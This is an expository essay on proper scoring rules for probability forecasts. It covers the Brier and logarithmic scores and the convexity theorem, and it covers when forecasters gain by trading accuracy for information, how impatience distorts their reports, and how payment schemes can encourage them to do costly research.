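# Proper scoring rules and agents that value information over accuracy

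## What a proper scoring rule rewards and what it assumes

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a forecaster a payment or a score based on the probability it stated and what then happened. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects to score best by stating the probability it really believes. Meteorologists began working on such rules around 1950 to grade rain forecasts. Economists now use proper scoring rules to find out what people believe, and statisticians use them to fit and compare predictive models. Public forecasting platforms such as Good Judgement Open and Metaculus use them to grade their users (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

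The basic theory covers a forecaster who reports a forecast, waits for the outcome and receives a score. The analysis is harder when the report also affects what the forecaster learns next, what other people believe, which action somebody takes, or whether anyone ever observes the outcome. The forecaster may then give up some score now for something it values more, such as information.

### One forecast of rain

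A forecaster must say tonight how likely it is to rain tomorrow. She believes the probability is p, which nobody else can see, and she reports r. The outcome y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Her score S(r, y) depends only on her report and the outcome, so the rule can motivate her to report r = p only if she cares about her score.

Before the outcome is known, her expected score is p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0). The rule is proper if, whatever p is, no report gives a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. The difference matters because it is easy to make a rule that is merely proper. Border observes in *Convexity and incentive design* that a flat fee is proper, since a forecaster who earns the same whatever she says loses nothing by being honest. A rule that pays 1 when the outcome she called likelier happens and 0 otherwise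 is also proper, but if her belief is 0.7, her expected score is the same whether she reports 0.51 or 0.99.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to remove a nuisance familiar at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters often found it easier to analyse the grading system than the weather, which tempted them into "hedging" or "playing the system". His remedy was a loss: the squared gap between forecast and outcome, summed over the categories (rain and no rain) and averaged over occasions, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. In his example of ten forecasts it rained three times. The forecaster's loss was 0.19, while someone who had said 0.3 on every occasion would have had 0.42. For a yes-or-no event it is simpler to count the gap once and turn the scale round so that higher is better:

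S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)²

Under the logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, a forecaster who reports a probability r of rain scores ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it does not. The score has no lower bound, so a forecaster who reports 0 for something that then happens scores minus infinity.

Suppose she believes 0.7. Four possible reports compare as follows.

| Report | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
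|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.765 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | −∞ |

Moving from 0.7 up to 0.9 gains her 0.08 on the Brier score if it rains and loses her 0.32 if it stays dry. At her own odds of seven to three that is a net loss of 0.04. Some algebra shows that 0.7 beats every other report too, including those missing from the table. The expected Brier score works out as

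1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

and r appears only in the last term, which vanishes when r = p. Brier warned that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

Other sensible-looking formulas fail this test. If the plain distance replaces the square, so that the score is 1 − |r − y|, the honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.58, while a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.70. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives a worse example, in which one ball is drawn at random from an urn holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A person who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives every colour a probability of zero has a total error of only 1, and so counts as more accurate even though one of the colours is certain to be drawn.

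### The convex function behind every proper score

Brier and Good had each proposed a single rule. In 1956 John McCarthy stated what all proper scoring rules have in common, but did not prove it. Hendrickson and Buehler published a proof in 1971, and Leonard Savage published his own treatment the same year. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, put the result in a rigorous form that covers almost any kind of outcome.

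Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is p. The theorem says that a score is proper exactly when G is convex, meaning that its curve never bends downwards, and the scores come from the tangent lines of G. The score is strictly proper when the curve has no straight stretches either. For a yes-or-no event, with G′ for the slope of G, every proper score has the form

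S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)·G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r·G′(r)

(There is a technical proviso: scores must be finite, except that a forecaster may score minus infinity when something happens to which she gave no chance at all.)

The reason is easiest to see on a graph with belief on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and expected score on the vertical axis. Once the forecaster chooses a report r, only two scores are possible, so her expected score is a straight line in her belief, running from S(r, 0) at the left edge to S(r, 1) at the right. Each report therefore gives a line. The two formulas above describe the line that touches G at r, and since G is convex, that line lies on or below the curve everywhere else. A forecaster with belief p wants the line that is highest at p, and she gets it by reporting p, because that line touches the curve there. The converse also holds. Under any proper score,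 the honest report gives the highest line at each belief, so G is the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, and such an edge is always convex.

For the Brier score G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), a curve that sags from 1 at either end to 0.75 in the middle. The line for a report of 0.9 runs from 0.19 to 0.99 and passes through 0.75 at a belief of 0.7, where the curve stands at 0.79. The gap of 0.04 is the misreport cost: the expected score that a forecaster loses by reporting r when she believes p. In general it is the height of the curve above the tangent,

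G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)·(p − r)

which for the Brier score comes to (r − p)². For the logarithmic score it comes to p·ln(p/r) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), which statisticians know as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

An agent loses little expected score by slightly misreporting its belief. Under the Brier score, a report 0.01 away from the belief loses 0.0001 and one 0.1 away loses 0.01, so ten times the distance means a hundred times the loss. Something similar holds for any proper score with a smooth G, because a smooth curve separates slowly from its tangent. The Brier loss depends only on the distance between the report r and the belief p, while the logarithmic loss also depends on the value of p. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 0.001 when one believes 0.01 loses almost ninety times as much as reporting 0.491 when one believes 0.5, though both reports are off by 0.009.

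Mark Schervish gave this difference a practical meaning in 1989. Suppose each person who hears the forecast carries an umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds some threshold, which depends on how much they mind getting wet and how much they mind carrying the umbrella. A misreport harms only those whose threshold lies between the true belief and the report. Schervish showed that, under some continuity conditions, a proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of such losses over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, as Gneiting and Raftery note, while the logarithmic score weights thresholds near 0 and 1 very heavily.

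Levinstein uses the theorem to answer the philosophical objection that the idea of being close to the truth gives no reason to favour squared distance over plain distance. He argues that a person who does not yet know which decisions she will use her beliefs for, and who averages over the ones she might face, will value those beliefs by a proper score. Which proper score she uses depends on the decisions she expects. The choice of score also matters for grading, because two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out.

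### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem is about the expected score, p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0). It applies to a real forecaster only if she tries to maximise this quantity and nothing else, and only if her report r affects it through S alone. These conditions, together with one about where p came from, can be separated into four assumptions.

**One assumption is that the forecaster cares only about its expected score.** Border includes this in the set-up of his proof. The assumption fails in an ordinary forecasting contest with a single prize, where entrants can often raise their chance of winning by reporting more extreme beliefs than they hold (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). It also fails for anyone who dislikes risk.

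**A proper scoring rule assumes that the report changes neither the outcome nor whether anyone observes it.** *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives the example of a television network that asks how likely each of two new shows is to draw ten million viewers. The network can air only one of them in the slot, so nobody will learn how the other would have done. The paper also mentions employees who forecast the launch date of their own company's product and may be able to delay it.

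One assumption is that the report doesn't affect what the forecaster later learns or earns. This can fail for stock analysts, who rely on company managers for information and also forecast those companies' earnings. In the model that *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (Lim, 2001) tested against individual analysts' forecasts, a more optimistic forecast improves the analyst's access to management.

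A proper scoring rule assumes that the forecaster already has the relevant information. But an investor may ask an analyst how likely a project is to succeed before the analyst has done the research, whose cost the analyst would have to bear. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) notes that a proper score may give such an analyst no reason to start. The problem dates back to McCarthy's 1956 paper. In a 1981 letter describing that paper, McCarthy recalled wanting to pay a weatherman in a way that would lead him to state his actual probabilities and, as a further aim, to run experiments at his own expense.

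### Information trades

An information trade is one way to exploit a failure of the third assumption. The forecaster accepts a lower expected score on one report to learn something worth more later. Suppose the rain forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.7, and the airport switches on an expensive radar only when her forecast is above 0.85. The radar's readings would sharpen her forecasts for the rest of the week. Reporting 0.9 lowers her expected score tonight by 0.04, but she comes out ahead if the readings raise her later scores by more than that in total.

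Something similar seems to have happened on Wall Street. In *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, Ke and Yu (2006) studied the years before Regulation Fair Disclosure, the US rule that stopped companies from briefing favoured analysts in private. Analysts who issued an optimistic forecast first and a pessimistic one before the earnings announcement, a pattern that pleases management, forecast earnings more accurately than their colleagues.

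To an observer, a bad forecast made for this reason can look like one made for several other reasons. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) offers useful terms for telling them apart. Consistency is the match between a forecaster's judgment and her forecast, quality is the match between her forecasts and what happens, and value is the benefit that users get from the forecast. An honest error reduces quality but not consistency. For example, a forecaster might misread the charts, come to believe 0.7 when the evidence supported 0.4, and report 0.7. A proper score can't prevent this error, because it can at most make her say what she believes.

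A forecaster is poorly calibrated when, over many forecasts, events happen more or less often than the stated probabilities imply. In a set of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only half the time when the stated chance was 80 per cent or more. The forecasters may have believed those numbers. A forecaster who repeatedly traded accuracy for information could leave a similar record, so poor calibration alone does not show whether anyone misreported.

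Dishonesty for gain is harder to separate from an information trade, because in both the forecaster says something other than what she thinks. Meteorologists call both hedging, which Murphy and Epstein defined, in a passage that Wilson quotes, as any difference between a forecaster's judgment and the forecast. The two differ in what the forecaster gets in return. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, weigh two explanations for analysts' overly positive stock recommendations. Either the analysts really are too optimistic, which is honest error, or they distort their advice to bring in trading commissions and underwriting business, which is misreporting for money. The rain forecaster who wants the radar gains only readings from tonight's report, and she may not want to mislead anyone about the weather. In real cases the two motives are usually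 mixed. The analysts in Ke and Yu's study were also less likely to lose their jobs, so the same biased forecast may have brought them both better information and a more secure salary.

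## When a less accurate report buys information

The rain forecaster who exaggerates to get the airport's radar switched on must judge how much its readings will improve her later scores. She can estimate this before seeing any readings, because a proper scoring rule determines how much a piece of evidence raises an honest forecaster's expected score.

### What free evidence is worth

Let p be her belief now and q her belief once she has seen the evidence. She doesn't yet know q, but she can list the possible results and say how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she revises her beliefs by conditioning: on seeing a result, she adopts the probability she already gave to rain on the supposition of that result. The possible values of q then average out to p. With belief q an honest forecaster expects to score G(q), so the value of information is

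E[G(q)] − G(p)

where E is the average over the possible results. This is never negative. G is convex, and the average height of a convex curve at several points is at least its height at the average of those points. Under a strictly proper score the value is positive whenever the evidence has some chance of changing her mind.

For the Brier score, the formula gives the average of (q − p)², which is the variance of the agent's updated belief. In an example of Levinstein's, Alice thinks her baseball team has an even chance of winning. The chance is 0.75 if Jake is pitching and 0.25 if he isn't, and the team's website lists the pitcher. Looking it up is worth 0.0625 to her. She could instead try a source that has a one in five chance of telling her the result of the game and otherwise tells her nothing, which is worth 0.05. Under the logarithmic score, the second source is worth more than the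 website, 0.139 compared with 0.131. So two people with the same beliefs may look for different evidence because they are scored by different proper rules. If a source charges a fee, Alice should pay up to the value of the information it offers.

I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic score, published a more general argument in 1967, in a paper on the principle that one should use all the evidence one has. Someone who will see free evidence before choosing an action, such as which forecast to state, can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. If she instead picks the best action for each possible result, she can't do worse on average. Frank Ramsey had made the argument earlier in a note he never published, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds it in a neglected article that Hosiasson published in 1931. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value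 of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits the version for strictly proper scores to Graham Oddie, who published it in 1997.

Under a strictly proper score, Alice expects her own belief to do better than any other, yet she expects to do better still by changing it. Pettigrew's answer to this apparent contradiction is that she prefers 0.5 to any other particular number, including 0.75 and 0.25. Her plan to move to 0.75 if Jake is pitching and to 0.25 if he isn't is not a particular number, and she can't carry it out until she knows who is pitching.

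True evidence can still make her less accurate. Pettigrew imagines someone who gives sun 0.1, wind 0.4 and rain 0.5, as the only possibilities, on a day that is sunny. She learns that it isn't rainy and moves to 0.2 for sun and 0.8 for wind. Her average Brier score over the three, on a scale where higher is better, falls from 0.593 to 0.573 because most of the probability she took from rain went to wind. The theorem guarantees only that such losses are outweighed on average, as judged by her own probabilities.

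A person may expect evidence to worsen the accuracy score of someone whose beliefs differ from his. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and thinks a satellite picture is equally likely to move her to 1 or to 0.8. A colleague who is certain that it will rain expects the picture to worsen her Brier score, from 0.990 to 0.982. If he cares about her score, he has a reason to hide the picture from her. According to *More on strong open-mindedness* (Pruss 2026), someone who shares her view of how the evidence bears on the question can have this reason under the Brier score but never under the logarithmic score.

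### A model with two reports

Suppose a health agency asks an epidemiologist how likely it is that flu cases will pass a certain level this winter, and she believes the probability is 0.45. In January the agency will ask her how likely it is that a new vaccine works better than the old one, which she currently puts at 0.5. Hospital records will answer both questions by the summer, so the agency can score both forecasts whatever she reports. But if her flu forecast is 0.5 or higher, the agency will run a quick vaccine trial before January and show her the result. For simplicity, assume that the trial always gives the right answer and has no effect on this winter's flu.

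Let V(r) be the value, for the vaccine forecast, of the evidence she gets after reporting r on flu. Let δ be the weight she gives to January's score relative to today's: 1 if she cares about them equally, less if she discounts the future. A report of r instead of p loses her the misreport cost today and changes her expected score in January by V(r) − V(p). It therefore pays exactly when

misreport cost < δ·[V(r) − V(p)]

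If she honestly reports 0.45, there is no trial, and she expects to score 0.7525 on flu and 0.75 on the vaccine. If she reports 0.5, her expected flu score drops to 0.75, but she will learn the answer about the vaccine from the trial and score 1 on it. The misreport lowers her expected flu score by 0.0025 and the trial raises her expected vaccine score by 0.25, so misreporting is better for her whenever δ is above 0.01. The same holds under the logarithmic score, where the loss is 0.005 and the gain is 0.693, an even larger gain relative to the loss than under the Brier score.

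If she weights the two scores equally, she would make the same trade for almost any initial belief. Someone who believes 0.05 loses 0.2025 by reporting 0.5, which is still less than 0.25. The agency would receive the same report of 0.5 from her and from the colleague who believes 0.45, and could not tell them apart. The agency could raise the threshold, but it would have to reach 0.95 to deter a forecaster at 0.45.

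A less informative trial gives fewer people a reason to misreport. If the result would only move her from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.25, the trial is worth 0.0625, and she will misreport by at most 0.25 to get it. In general, when an honest report would bring her no evidence, misreporting is worthwhile under the Brier score if the distance to the threshold is less than √δ times the standard deviation of the belief she will hold in January.

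A forecaster can also gain by trading accuracy for information when there is no sharp threshold. If the agency runs the trial with a probability equal to her flu forecast, each hundredth she adds to the forecast raises her expected January score by 0.0025. The expected score she loses by misreporting grows with the square of the distance between her report and her belief. With δ = 1, her best report is 0.125 above her belief, as long as that is below 1, so if she believes 0.45 she reports 0.575. Every forecaster shades her report under this rule, including those who would have been far from a threshold.

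This depends on the flu forecast being her only way to get the trial. If she could ask for it openly and expect the agency to agree, she could report 0.45 and still learn the answer. Similarly, a trader in a prediction market can stay silent, giving up a profit now for a better one later.

### Evidence that arrives regardless

In *Forward-looking scoring rules* (April 2026), the philosopher Alexander Pruss considers someone who cares about the accuracy of her beliefs over her whole life. He proves that she can't benefit later from adopting an inaccurate belief now if her evidence follows a fixed schedule. On such a schedule, she learns at each moment which of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true, the possibilities get finer over time, and her beliefs don't affect what she will see. If a proper score measures the accuracy of her belief at every moment, the lifetime total of those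 scores is itself a proper score for her current belief.

His proof uses a theorem that Hilary Greaves and David Wallace published in 2006, which says that conditioning gives the highest expected score of any response to evidence under any proper rule. The agent could keep her belief p and condition it on whatever she learns, or she could first switch to some belief q and condition that instead. Switching and then conditioning is another way of responding to the same evidence, so by the theorem its expected score can't be higher. This is true at every moment, so it is also true of the sum of her scores.

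Her later scores alone would not be strictly proper, because two sets of beliefs might differ only about what tomorrow's evidence will be. Once the evidence was in, they would agree completely and get the same score. The total also includes her score today, so it is strictly proper as long as the underlying score is.

Pruss at first worried that the theorem might fail because an agent doesn't know when she will die, which makes the number of moments in the sum random. He retracted this the same day in *Epistemic utilities and death*, writing, "My conjecture was wrong" (Pruss 2026). If she dies, her later beliefs score nothing, whatever she believes now. If she lives, she knows that she is alive and conditions on it, so the score applies to a belief that already takes her survival into account. Propriety therefore holds as long as she can tell when she is alive. People who are asleep can't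 tell, so he suggests extending the proof by replacing death with unconsciousness or something like it.

The epidemiologist can report 0.5 and still believe 0.45, while Pruss's agent takes the false belief with her into everything she learns afterwards. Either can trade accuracy for information only if her report affects what evidence she receives. If the agency runs the trial whatever the flu forecast, or tosses a coin to decide, V(r) equals V(p), the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and any misreport loses score. By this reasoning, the US rule against private briefings should have weakened one motive for optimistic earnings forecasts, since a company could no longer reward such forecasts with information.

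### Raising the stakes

One response to misreporting is to pay more for accuracy. Suppose the agency pays K times the Brier score, and the forecaster also has some other interest in what she reports, such as a friend who sells flu medicine. Let D be the most she could gain through that interest by changing her report. Misreporting costs her K·(r − p)², so she will do it only if K·(r − p)² is no more than D, which means

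|r − p| ≤ √(D/K)

If D is $100 and K is $10,000, she will shift her forecast by at most 0.1. To lower that limit to 0.01, the agency would have to raise K to $1 million. Because of the square root, the agency has to quadruple K to halve the limit.

Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, derives a more general bound on misreporting. In his example, a company's strategy chief asks a division head to predict demand for a new product, and the division head wants the project to go ahead. The company adjusts her payment by its estimate of how much she wants the project, but that estimate may be wrong, which leaves her some incentive to misreport. The bound on her misreport depends on the size of the error in the estimate and on how sharply the function G curves. For a Brier score multiplied by K, the bound is √(D/K), where D is the error. Boutilier also points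 out that a misreport hurts the company only if it changes the decision, so G needs to curve sharply only near the forecasts at which the decision switches, which could make the remedy much cheaper.

If the agency multiplies both forecasts' scores by K, the forecaster is just as willing to misreport to get the vaccine trial. The misreport then loses her K times 0.0025 points and the trial gains her K times 0.25, so K cancels when the two are compared. The table shows how far a forecaster who weights the two scores equally would shift her report from her true belief for an outside stake of 1 and for the trial.

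| K | Largest misreport for an outside stake of 1 | Largest misreport for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

If she has both motives, her misreport can be as large as √(δ·[V(r) − V(p)] + D/K). Larger stakes shrink only the D/K term. Whether they also curb her motive to gain information depends on why she wants it. If she wants the trial result so that she can choose a vaccine for her own children, its value to her doesn't grow with K, and larger stakes will curb that motive like any other outside interest.

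The agency could raise the stakes on the flu forecast alone. If it multiplied that score by 100, a forecaster whose probability is 0.45 would lose 0.25 in expected score by reporting 0.5, which just cancels her gain. A forecaster at 0.49 would still misreport, because she would lose only 0.01. If January's forecast can also unlock evidence for later forecasts, it needs higher stakes than those forecasts. Over a long series, the stakes would have to keep falling, and the last forecasts would hardly count.

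### Choosing what to believe

Philosophers discuss a similar trade in which a person changes what she believes, rather than what she says. Computer scientists and psychologists have long studied the choice between exploiting the option that looks best and exploring others to learn about them. *Exploring by Believing* extends this choice to belief. A belief that is less accurate on present evidence may lead to more learning, and so to more accuracy in the long run. The paper identifies the features of action that create this trade-off, argues that belief shares them, and concludes that it is sometimes rational to choose the belief that leads to more learning. For example, a chemist who takes an unlikely hypothesis more seriously than her evidence warrants may run experiments that nobody else would.

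Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, attacks the reasoning behind such trades. On that reasoning, if the point of belief is to reach some valuable state, such as having many true beliefs, then it can be right to believe something against the evidence if doing so leads to enough true beliefs about other things. In one of his cases, an atheist scientist is applying for a grant from a religious organisation. After careful thought, she has concluded that God doesn't exist, but she will get the grant only if she comes to believe that He does, and the research it pays for would teach her a great deal. Berker thinks it absurd to say that she ought, as a matter of epistemic rationality, to believe in God. He compares her trade-off with those in ethics that sacrifice one person to benefit others.

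The much-discussed Imps case illustrates the conflict with numbers. Emily can see a child playing on the lawn. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that there is a child on the lawn, each of the ten will come out with probability one half. If she is certain that there is no child on the lawn, all ten will come out. By believing what she sees, she loses nothing on the child in front of her, but her best credence for each of the others is 0.5, so her total Brier loss is 2.5. By denying what she sees, she loses 1 on that child and nothing on the ten. Philosophers disagree about whether she should deny it, and doing so does not improve her score on some other measures of accuracy.

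Emily gains because her belief makes the world easier to predict. She doesn't learn anything from the children that she would otherwise have missed. The chemist comes closer to trading accuracy for information, since her belief leads her to new evidence. Pruss's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the evidence she sees depends on what she believes. But she gives up more than the epidemiologist does, because the inflated belief affects every other decision she bases on it, and she updates from the wrong starting point when new results come in. If she can choose her experiments directly, she could keep the accurate belief and run the experiment anyway. The argument for exploring by believing is strongest for people who can't do this because they only pursue ideas they believe in.

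In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) also rejects the view that rational belief must match present evidence, but for a different reason. He considers people whose evidence gets worse over time, and argues that sensible rules for changing one's beliefs conflict with matching them to the evidence that remains. This weakens one objection to the chemist, but it does not justify choosing beliefs for their effects.

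Berker's complaint is weak against the epidemiologist because her belief about flu follows her evidence throughout. The agency objects that she told it something she didn't believe.

### Getting paid sooner if the event happens

Impatience can distort a forecaster's report when the payment date depends on the outcome, even if the report has no effect on what anyone learns. If the date is fixed, discounting the future shrinks every possible payment by the same proportion, so she still reports honestly.

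Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, illustrate this with a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the opening game. A forecaster must say how likely Alice is to win the match, and she receives her payment as soon as the result is known. Alice may win in game two, but Bob can't win before game three. Suppose the forecaster values a payment after game two at 1 + i times the same payment after game three. If p is her belief that Alice will win the match and a is the chance that Alice wins it in game two, her best report under the Brier score is

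(p + a·i) / (1 + a·i)

If each game is a toss-up, p is 0.75 and a is 0.5. She reports 0.762 when i is 0.1 and 0.8 when i is 0.5. If she were asked about Bob instead, her report would be too low. When an event can either happen or be ruled out early, the distortion could raise or lower the report. For questions about when something will happen, Hoga and Lehmann show that impatience shifts probability towards earlier dates, and that extreme impatience puts all of it on the earliest possible date.

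A similar problem would arise in Pruss's uncertain-lifespan case if the forecaster had to fix her report in advance. Suppose she is estimating the chance of a war that she might not survive, and she cares only about payments she lives to collect. Her best report is the chance of war given that she survives, which is lower than the overall chance of war. Pruss's agent avoids this problem because the later score applies to the belief she holds once she knows she is alive.

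Hoga and Lehmann looked for the effect on Metaculus, which awards points soon after a question resolves. They compared 775 questions that resolved on a set date with 798 that could resolve early only if the event happened, and studied 202 forecasters who had answered many of both kinds. Among events that happened 30 per cent of the time, the average forecast was 32.9 per cent for fixed-date questions and 36.4 per cent for the others. Among events that happened 70 per cent of the time, forecasts on questions that could resolve early averaged 79 per cent. The gap remained when they compared each forecaster's own forecasts on the two kinds of question and balanced the two kinds by topic.

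The gap seems too large for impatience alone to explain. A forecaster who believes 0.7 would report 0.79 only if they valued points for an early "yes" about 60 per cent more than points at the closing date, yet half of the forecasts covered 118 days or less. Forecasters may also expect too much to happen. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they can't separate time preference from a bias tied to this kind of question. They think such a bias is unlikely because forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions that asked whether something would not happen, but a general tendency to overestimate change would also produce that pattern.

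They consider offsetting the discount with payments that grow over time, which requires knowing how impatient each forecaster is, and correcting the forecasts afterwards, which requires knowing how far each one strayed. For most purposes they prefer to ask whether the event will have happened by a set date and to hold back the reward until then, even if the answer is known much sooner. But a forecaster may care very little about a reward twenty years away.

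## Paying a forecaster to find things out

McCarthy hoped that the right payment would lead a weatherman to run experiments at his own expense. A proper score alone doesn't ensure this, because it makes honest reporting the best policy for any belief, even one formed without any work. Gathering evidence may take money, working hours or, for a language model that searches before it forecasts, computation. An agent will gather evidence only if its value, E[G(q)] − G(p), is at least as great as the value of the resources used. The same evidence can be worth several times more under one proper score than under another.

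### One piece of research under two scores

Suppose an investor asks an analyst how likely a project is to succeed, and both start with a probability of 0.5. Research would move the analyst's probability to either 0.8 or 0.2, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Payments are scaled so that the smallest the investor will make is 0 and the largest is 1.

Under the Brier score, she expects 0.75 if she skips the research and reports 0.5. If she does the research, her belief moves to 0.8 or 0.2 and she expects 0.84, so the research is worth 0.09 to her. Suppose the investor instead pays her 1 if she reports more than 0.5 and the project succeeds, or less than 0.5 and it fails, and nothing otherwise. Her chance of payment is 0.5 without the research and 0.8 with it, so the research is worth 0.30. Plotted against her belief, her expected score is now two straight lines that meet at 0.5, and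 economists call such a score V-shaped.

If the research costs the analyst $300, the investor must set the largest payment at $1,000 under the V-shaped score and at about $3,330 under the Brier score. The Brier score is also expensive because an analyst who reports 0.5 without doing any research is guaranteed $2,500, while under the V-shaped score she would expect $500.

The V-shaped score gives the forecaster a stronger incentive, but the investor gets a less precise report. Because the score is proper but not strictly proper, he can rely on her report only to show which side of 0.5 her probability is on. That is enough if he knows the research can only lead to 0.8 or 0.2, but if it could have led to 0.6 or 0.95, he can't tell which.

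The V-shaped score also does not deter an analyst from misreporting to gain information when the report and the belief are on the same side of the V. If a report of 0.9 would unlock some useful data, an analyst who believes 0.8 can report 0.9 without lowering their expected score.

The V-shaped score also doesn't encourage her to double-check. Suppose that after reaching 0.8 she could buy a second, independent piece of research of the same quality. Her belief would rise to 0.94 if it agreed with the first and return to 0.5 if it disagreed. Neither result would give her a reason to switch sides, so the second piece would add nothing to her expected score. Under the Brier score, it would add 0.042.

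Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, point out that adding a small share of a strictly proper score makes honest reporting uniquely best again. With nine parts V-shape and one part Brier score, the first piece of research is worth 0.279, close to the full 0.30. But the incentive for an exact report is weak. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.8 now loses 0.001, a tenth of the loss under the Brier score alone, and an outside stake could move her report about three times as far.

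### Why the kink belongs at the prior

Li and colleagues consider an agent who decides once whether to investigate, and a principal who must keep every payment between 0 and 1. They prove that the V-shape gives the strongest incentive of any proper score if the lowest point of the V is at the prior, the agent's belief before investigating.

This is because evidence has value only where G bends, and the limits on payments restrict how much G can bend. The slope of G at a report r is the gap between the two payments, S(r, 1) − S(r, 0). As r goes from 0 to 1, the payment for success can rise by at most 1 and the payment for failure can fall by at most 1, so the slope can rise by at most 2. The Brier score spreads this rise evenly over all beliefs, while the V-shape concentrates it at the prior, where a bend adds most to the value of evidence.

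The Brier score weights all of Schervish's umbrella carriers equally, while a V-shaped score puts all the weight on the one whose threshold equals the prior. She is undecided before the research, so she has the most to gain from it.

A V-shaped payoff with its kink in the wrong place can remove the analyst's incentive to do research. Suppose she initially gives success a probability of 0.2, and research has a one in four chance of raising that to 0.5 and otherwise lowers it to 0.1. If the investor keeps the kink at 0.5, she can do no better than predict failure whatever she finds, so the research is worth nothing to her. He can move the kink to 0.2 by paying 1 for a correct prediction of success and 0.25 for a correct prediction of failure, which leaves her indifferent between the two predictions at her prior. The research is then worth 0.094 to her, compared with 0.03 under the Brier score.

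For a prior p, the value of research under the best V-shape is

E[max(q − p, 0)] / max(p, 1 − p)

The principal needs to know p to set the payments, but he doesn't need to know how likely each result is or how far it would move the agent. If he doesn't know p, the Brier score is a reasonable fallback. Li and colleagues show that when research is worth c under the best V-shape, it is worth at least c² under the Brier score. The analyst who starts at 0.5 is a worst case, because research worth 0.30 under the V-shape is worth exactly 0.30², or 0.09, under the Brier score. The proportional shortfall is greatest for weak evidence. For example, research worth 0.01 under the V-shape may be worth only 0.0001 under the Brier score. But no score chosen without knowledge of the prior can guarantee more than 32 times what the Brier score does.

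The problem arose in their own teaching. Students who mark each other's work need a reason to do it carefully, and one way to give them one is to score their marks against the teaching staff's. The usual method scores each item on the marking sheet separately and takes the average. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no items, each with a prior of 0.5, and careful reading has an independent one in ten chance of settling each item. Under the average of ten V-shaped scores, careful reading raises the expected score by 0.05. If each student may instead choose one item to be scored on, the gain is 0.33, because there is a 65 per cent chance that careful reading settles at least one. The student then has no reason to report the other nine carefully, although she has already done the reading.

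### Buying evidence a piece at a time

In many investigations, the investigator must decide repeatedly whether to keep going. A weather service can keep simulating tomorrow's weather from slightly different starting points, and each run takes about the same computer time. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024) presents a simple version of this problem, from joint work with George Noarov and Matthew Weinberg. Tomorrow somebody will toss a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Today an expert can toss it as often as she likes, at a cost of c per toss, before reporting the chance of heads. After n tosses and k heads, she believes the chance of heads tomorrow is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

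To compare scores fairly, the three researchers scale each one so that an expert who makes no tosses expects 0 and an expert who knows the coin perfectly expects 1 on average. If her belief is near p after n tosses, one more toss raises her expected score by about p(1 − p)·G″(p)/(2n²), where G″ measures how sharply G curves. She stops when this falls below c, which happens after roughly

n = √( p(1 − p)·G″(p) / (2c) )

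tosses. Suppose c is 0.0003. Under the Brier score, the formula gives 100 tosses for a fair coin but only 60 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Under the logarithmic score it gives about 93 tosses for either coin, because that score curves more sharply near 0 and 1, by just enough to cancel the factor p(1 − p).

The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many tosses. The number of tosses grows with the square root of 1/c, so the principal must multiply the payments by sixteen to get that many.

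The best score depends on which errors the principal minds most. Under the logarithmic score, the average error is within about 3 per cent of what the best possible score achieves, while under the Brier score it is about 10 per cent larger. The logarithmic score also beats the Brier score at reducing the average squared error, even though the Brier score is itself a squared error. The Brier score is almost ideal if the principal cares mainly about avoiding very large errors, because it leads the forecaster to toss coins near 0.5 the most, and large errors are likeliest for those coins. These results hold exactly only as the cost of a toss approaches zero, but Neyman reports simulations in which they also fit larger costs.

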